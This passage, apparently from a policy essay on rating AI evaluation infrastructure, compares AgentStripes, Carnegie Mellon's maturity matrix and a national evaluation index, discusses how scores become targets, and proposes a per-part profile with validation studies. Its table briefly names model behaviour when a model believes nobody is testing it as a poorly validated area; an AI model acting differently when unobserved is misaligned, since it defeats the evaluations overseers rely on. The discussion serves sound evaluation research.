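A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation earns 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. An adequate one that judges can see in the code earns 0.67 × 0.7, or about 0.47. A developer could therefore score slightly higher by documenting a strong safeguard than by implementing an adequate one. Naik and colleagues limit this problem with gates, which are minimum requirements that apply regardless of the total score. For example, an agent can't get more than two stripes unless test runs have demonstrated its main safety behaviours.

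In a trial of the scale, language models judged 30 public agents without running them. Seventeen received one stripe and one received two. The level of the other 12 was undetermined, mostly because the judges hadn't seen a file they needed. "Undetermined" is a better result than zero here, since scoring these agents zero would have penalised them for a gap in the assessment.

Naik and colleagues also measured how reliable their levels were. They examined other maturity, readiness and governance models for agents and found none published with a measure of agreement on its level assignments. When a new panel of judges saw the same evidence, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same. When both the panel and the selection of files changed, only 11 of 22 stayed the same, which is no better than chance after allowing for how common each level was.

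The judges' individual ratings still agreed closely in the second comparison. But agreement was measured only on capabilities that both panels had rated, so the measure left out the missing files that changed the levels. The overall grade can therefore be unreliable even when judges agree closely on each item.

The final levels depended much more on the gates than on the weights. Random changes to the weights and some related settings altered at most one of the 30 levels, but relaxing the safety gate by one point altered 13. Naik and colleagues chose that gate's threshold by their own judgement and revised the rules after seeing early results. All the judges were models from one company's family, so they may share the same mistakes.

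**Carnegie Mellon's maturity matrix**, from *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), is a tool for grading how an organisation develops an AI system. It divides development into stages, from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring the system afterwards. At each stage, an outside assessor grades several aspects as Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading, with separate grades for process and outcome. A team might plan carefully how a tool will fit into its colleagues' work (a good process) and still produce one that fits badly (a poor outcome).

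The assessor then gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest is for systems the assessor didn't have enough access to judge, so a company can't get a better grade by withholding evidence.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on a private firm's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's system for allocating housing help. In interviews with 11 people involved, they learned, for example, that managers had pushed for the document tool with little evidence that it was feasible. But they collected no data on outcomes in either trial, so half of the matrix remains largely untested.

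Six experts who saw a presentation of the method were mostly positive, but one thought it less suited to general-purpose AI. Another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance. The matrix is probably more useful to a hospital or council buying an AI tool than to someone testing a frontier model.

### The case for an index

An index can expose a gap that is easy to miss in a long report. Agarwal and Jain's score of zero for the independent verification of agentic AI is a good example, despite the weaknesses of their method. A funder can see from it that another agent benchmark may be less useful than paying someone to check results on the existing ones.

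It can also keep people from confusing poor evaluation with poor capability. Indian developers had reported no results in four of the eight areas. A minister might take this to mean that Indian models can't do those things, when it may only mean that nobody has published a test. Agarwal and Jain suggest requiring publicly funded developers to disclose results and test conditions for a set list of benchmarks, with outsiders verifying some of the results.

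The third attraction is that scores can be compared over time. An institute that scored the field every year by the same rules could see whether independent checks were becoming more common. Without fixed rules, people tend to judge progress by the incident or announcement they remember best.

### The case against

The most serious objection is that an index can count a benchmark's adoption as evidence of its validity. Standardisation and participation make up half of Agarwal and Jain's total, and both measure how many developers use a benchmark. τ-bench was popular even though an agent that did nothing could pass many of its airline tasks. If more developers had reported τ-bench scores, its area would have looked more mature on the index and the faulty scores would have spread further. Technology readiness levels avoid this problem because a technology, such as a sensor, has to work in realistic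 conditions to move up, regardless of who uses it.

Scores also tend to become targets. A government that wanted a better national score could ask its developers to run a few old, easy benchmarks, which would raise coverage but teach people little about the models. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a checkbox exercise, and Kim and colleagues worry about companies complying only for show. The danger is greatest for criteria that are easy to satisfy on paper, because a policy document is much easier to fake than a second team's successful rerun.

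Models also outgrow tests, which makes changes in a score hard to interpret. Suppose four developers all report results on the same coding benchmark until their models saturate it. Two then switch to one harder test, and two switch to another. The standardisation score falls from 2 to 1, even though the new tests are more useful than the old one. If all four had kept reporting the saturated benchmark, the score would have stayed at its maximum.

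Even the sample of models goes out of date quickly. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.6 since August, so a new edition of the index would need a different set of four models. Any change in the scores could then reflect what the new models' developers chose to publish.

These objections apply mainly to combining everything into one score. Separate scores can still be misused, but they let a reader see, for example, when an improvement came from wider adoption and nobody had checked the results. Most decisions don't need a total. A funder wants to know what is missing, and a regulator wants to know whether a particular kind of test is good enough for a particular rule.

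### A profile instead of a total

A profile describes each part of the infrastructure separately. Maturity also varies within the parts, so a single grade for "standards" would hide the difference between simple benchmarks and red-teaming. The table gives a rough picture of where each part stood in December 2026.

| Part | Most developed | Least developed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | Automated benchmarks, with guidance agreed by nine countries and the EU | Red-teaming and propensity tests, with no agreed guidance |
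| Validation data | Questions with answers that experts can check, and repeat runs on open models | Outcomes of catastrophic misuse, and behaviour when a model is sure nobody is testing it |
| Tooling | Open harnesses, readable logs and a shared format for results | Private attack tools and test environments that outsiders can't run |
| Feedback loop | Repairs by the people who own the faulty test | Reports from outsiders, and checks of predictions against real use |

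Tooling is probably the most mature area. In Apollo's terms it has reached the middle stage, because many organisations already use the same software though no law requires it. Standards have also reached that stage for automated benchmarks but are still nascent for most other tests.

Validation data are the weakest part for the tests that matter most to release decisions, and better software can't make up for this. The minimum rule is useful here, but it should be applied to one decision at a time. If a developer wants to rely on a low score from a bioweapons test, and nobody knows whether such scores predict what novices can do with the model, excellent logs don't make the conclusion much more reliable. If the rule were applied to the whole field, it would give a zero because of the hardest tests and hide progress on the others.

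Each entry should also include a date and its supporting evidence. Much of the testing inside companies is private, so there should be a separate mark for "unknown", which would be more accurate than a low grade. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and entries in a profile should do the same.

### What would validate a profile

A profile is itself a measurement, so it needs testing, starting with whether independent raters agree. The AgentStripes results show that giving every rater the same documents isn't enough. Each rater should also collect evidence separately, because in practice much of the disagreement will come from differences in what they find. The rules should be set before rating starts, and some raters should have had no part in designing the profile.

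Agreement would still not show that the ratings are valid. Naik and colleagues describe another composite score for agents. It had a correlation of 0.83 with 15 deployment managers' opinions of readiness, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. That is encouraging, but the managers could be wrong about which agents are ready.

A better test is whether the ratings predict which results hold up. Naik and colleagues have proposed a study of this kind for AgentStripes. People who haven't seen the levels would measure how often agents fail when a tool breaks or someone attacks them. To test a profile of evaluation in the same way, researchers could rate a set of agent tests on their standards, validation data, tooling and feedback loops. A separate team that hasn't seen the ratings would then rerun every test and look for serious faults.

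Such a study would have to be fairly large. If the team found serious faults in 40% of the poorly rated tests and 15% of the highly rated ones, 15 tests in each group would be too few to rule out chance, but 60 would be enough.

The researchers should compare tests of the same kind, since a simulated company network has more ways to go wrong than a multiple-choice quiz. They would also need equal access to both groups, because faults are easier to find in a test with public code and complete logs. A study that relied on published material could therefore make the best-documented tests look less reliable than the rest.
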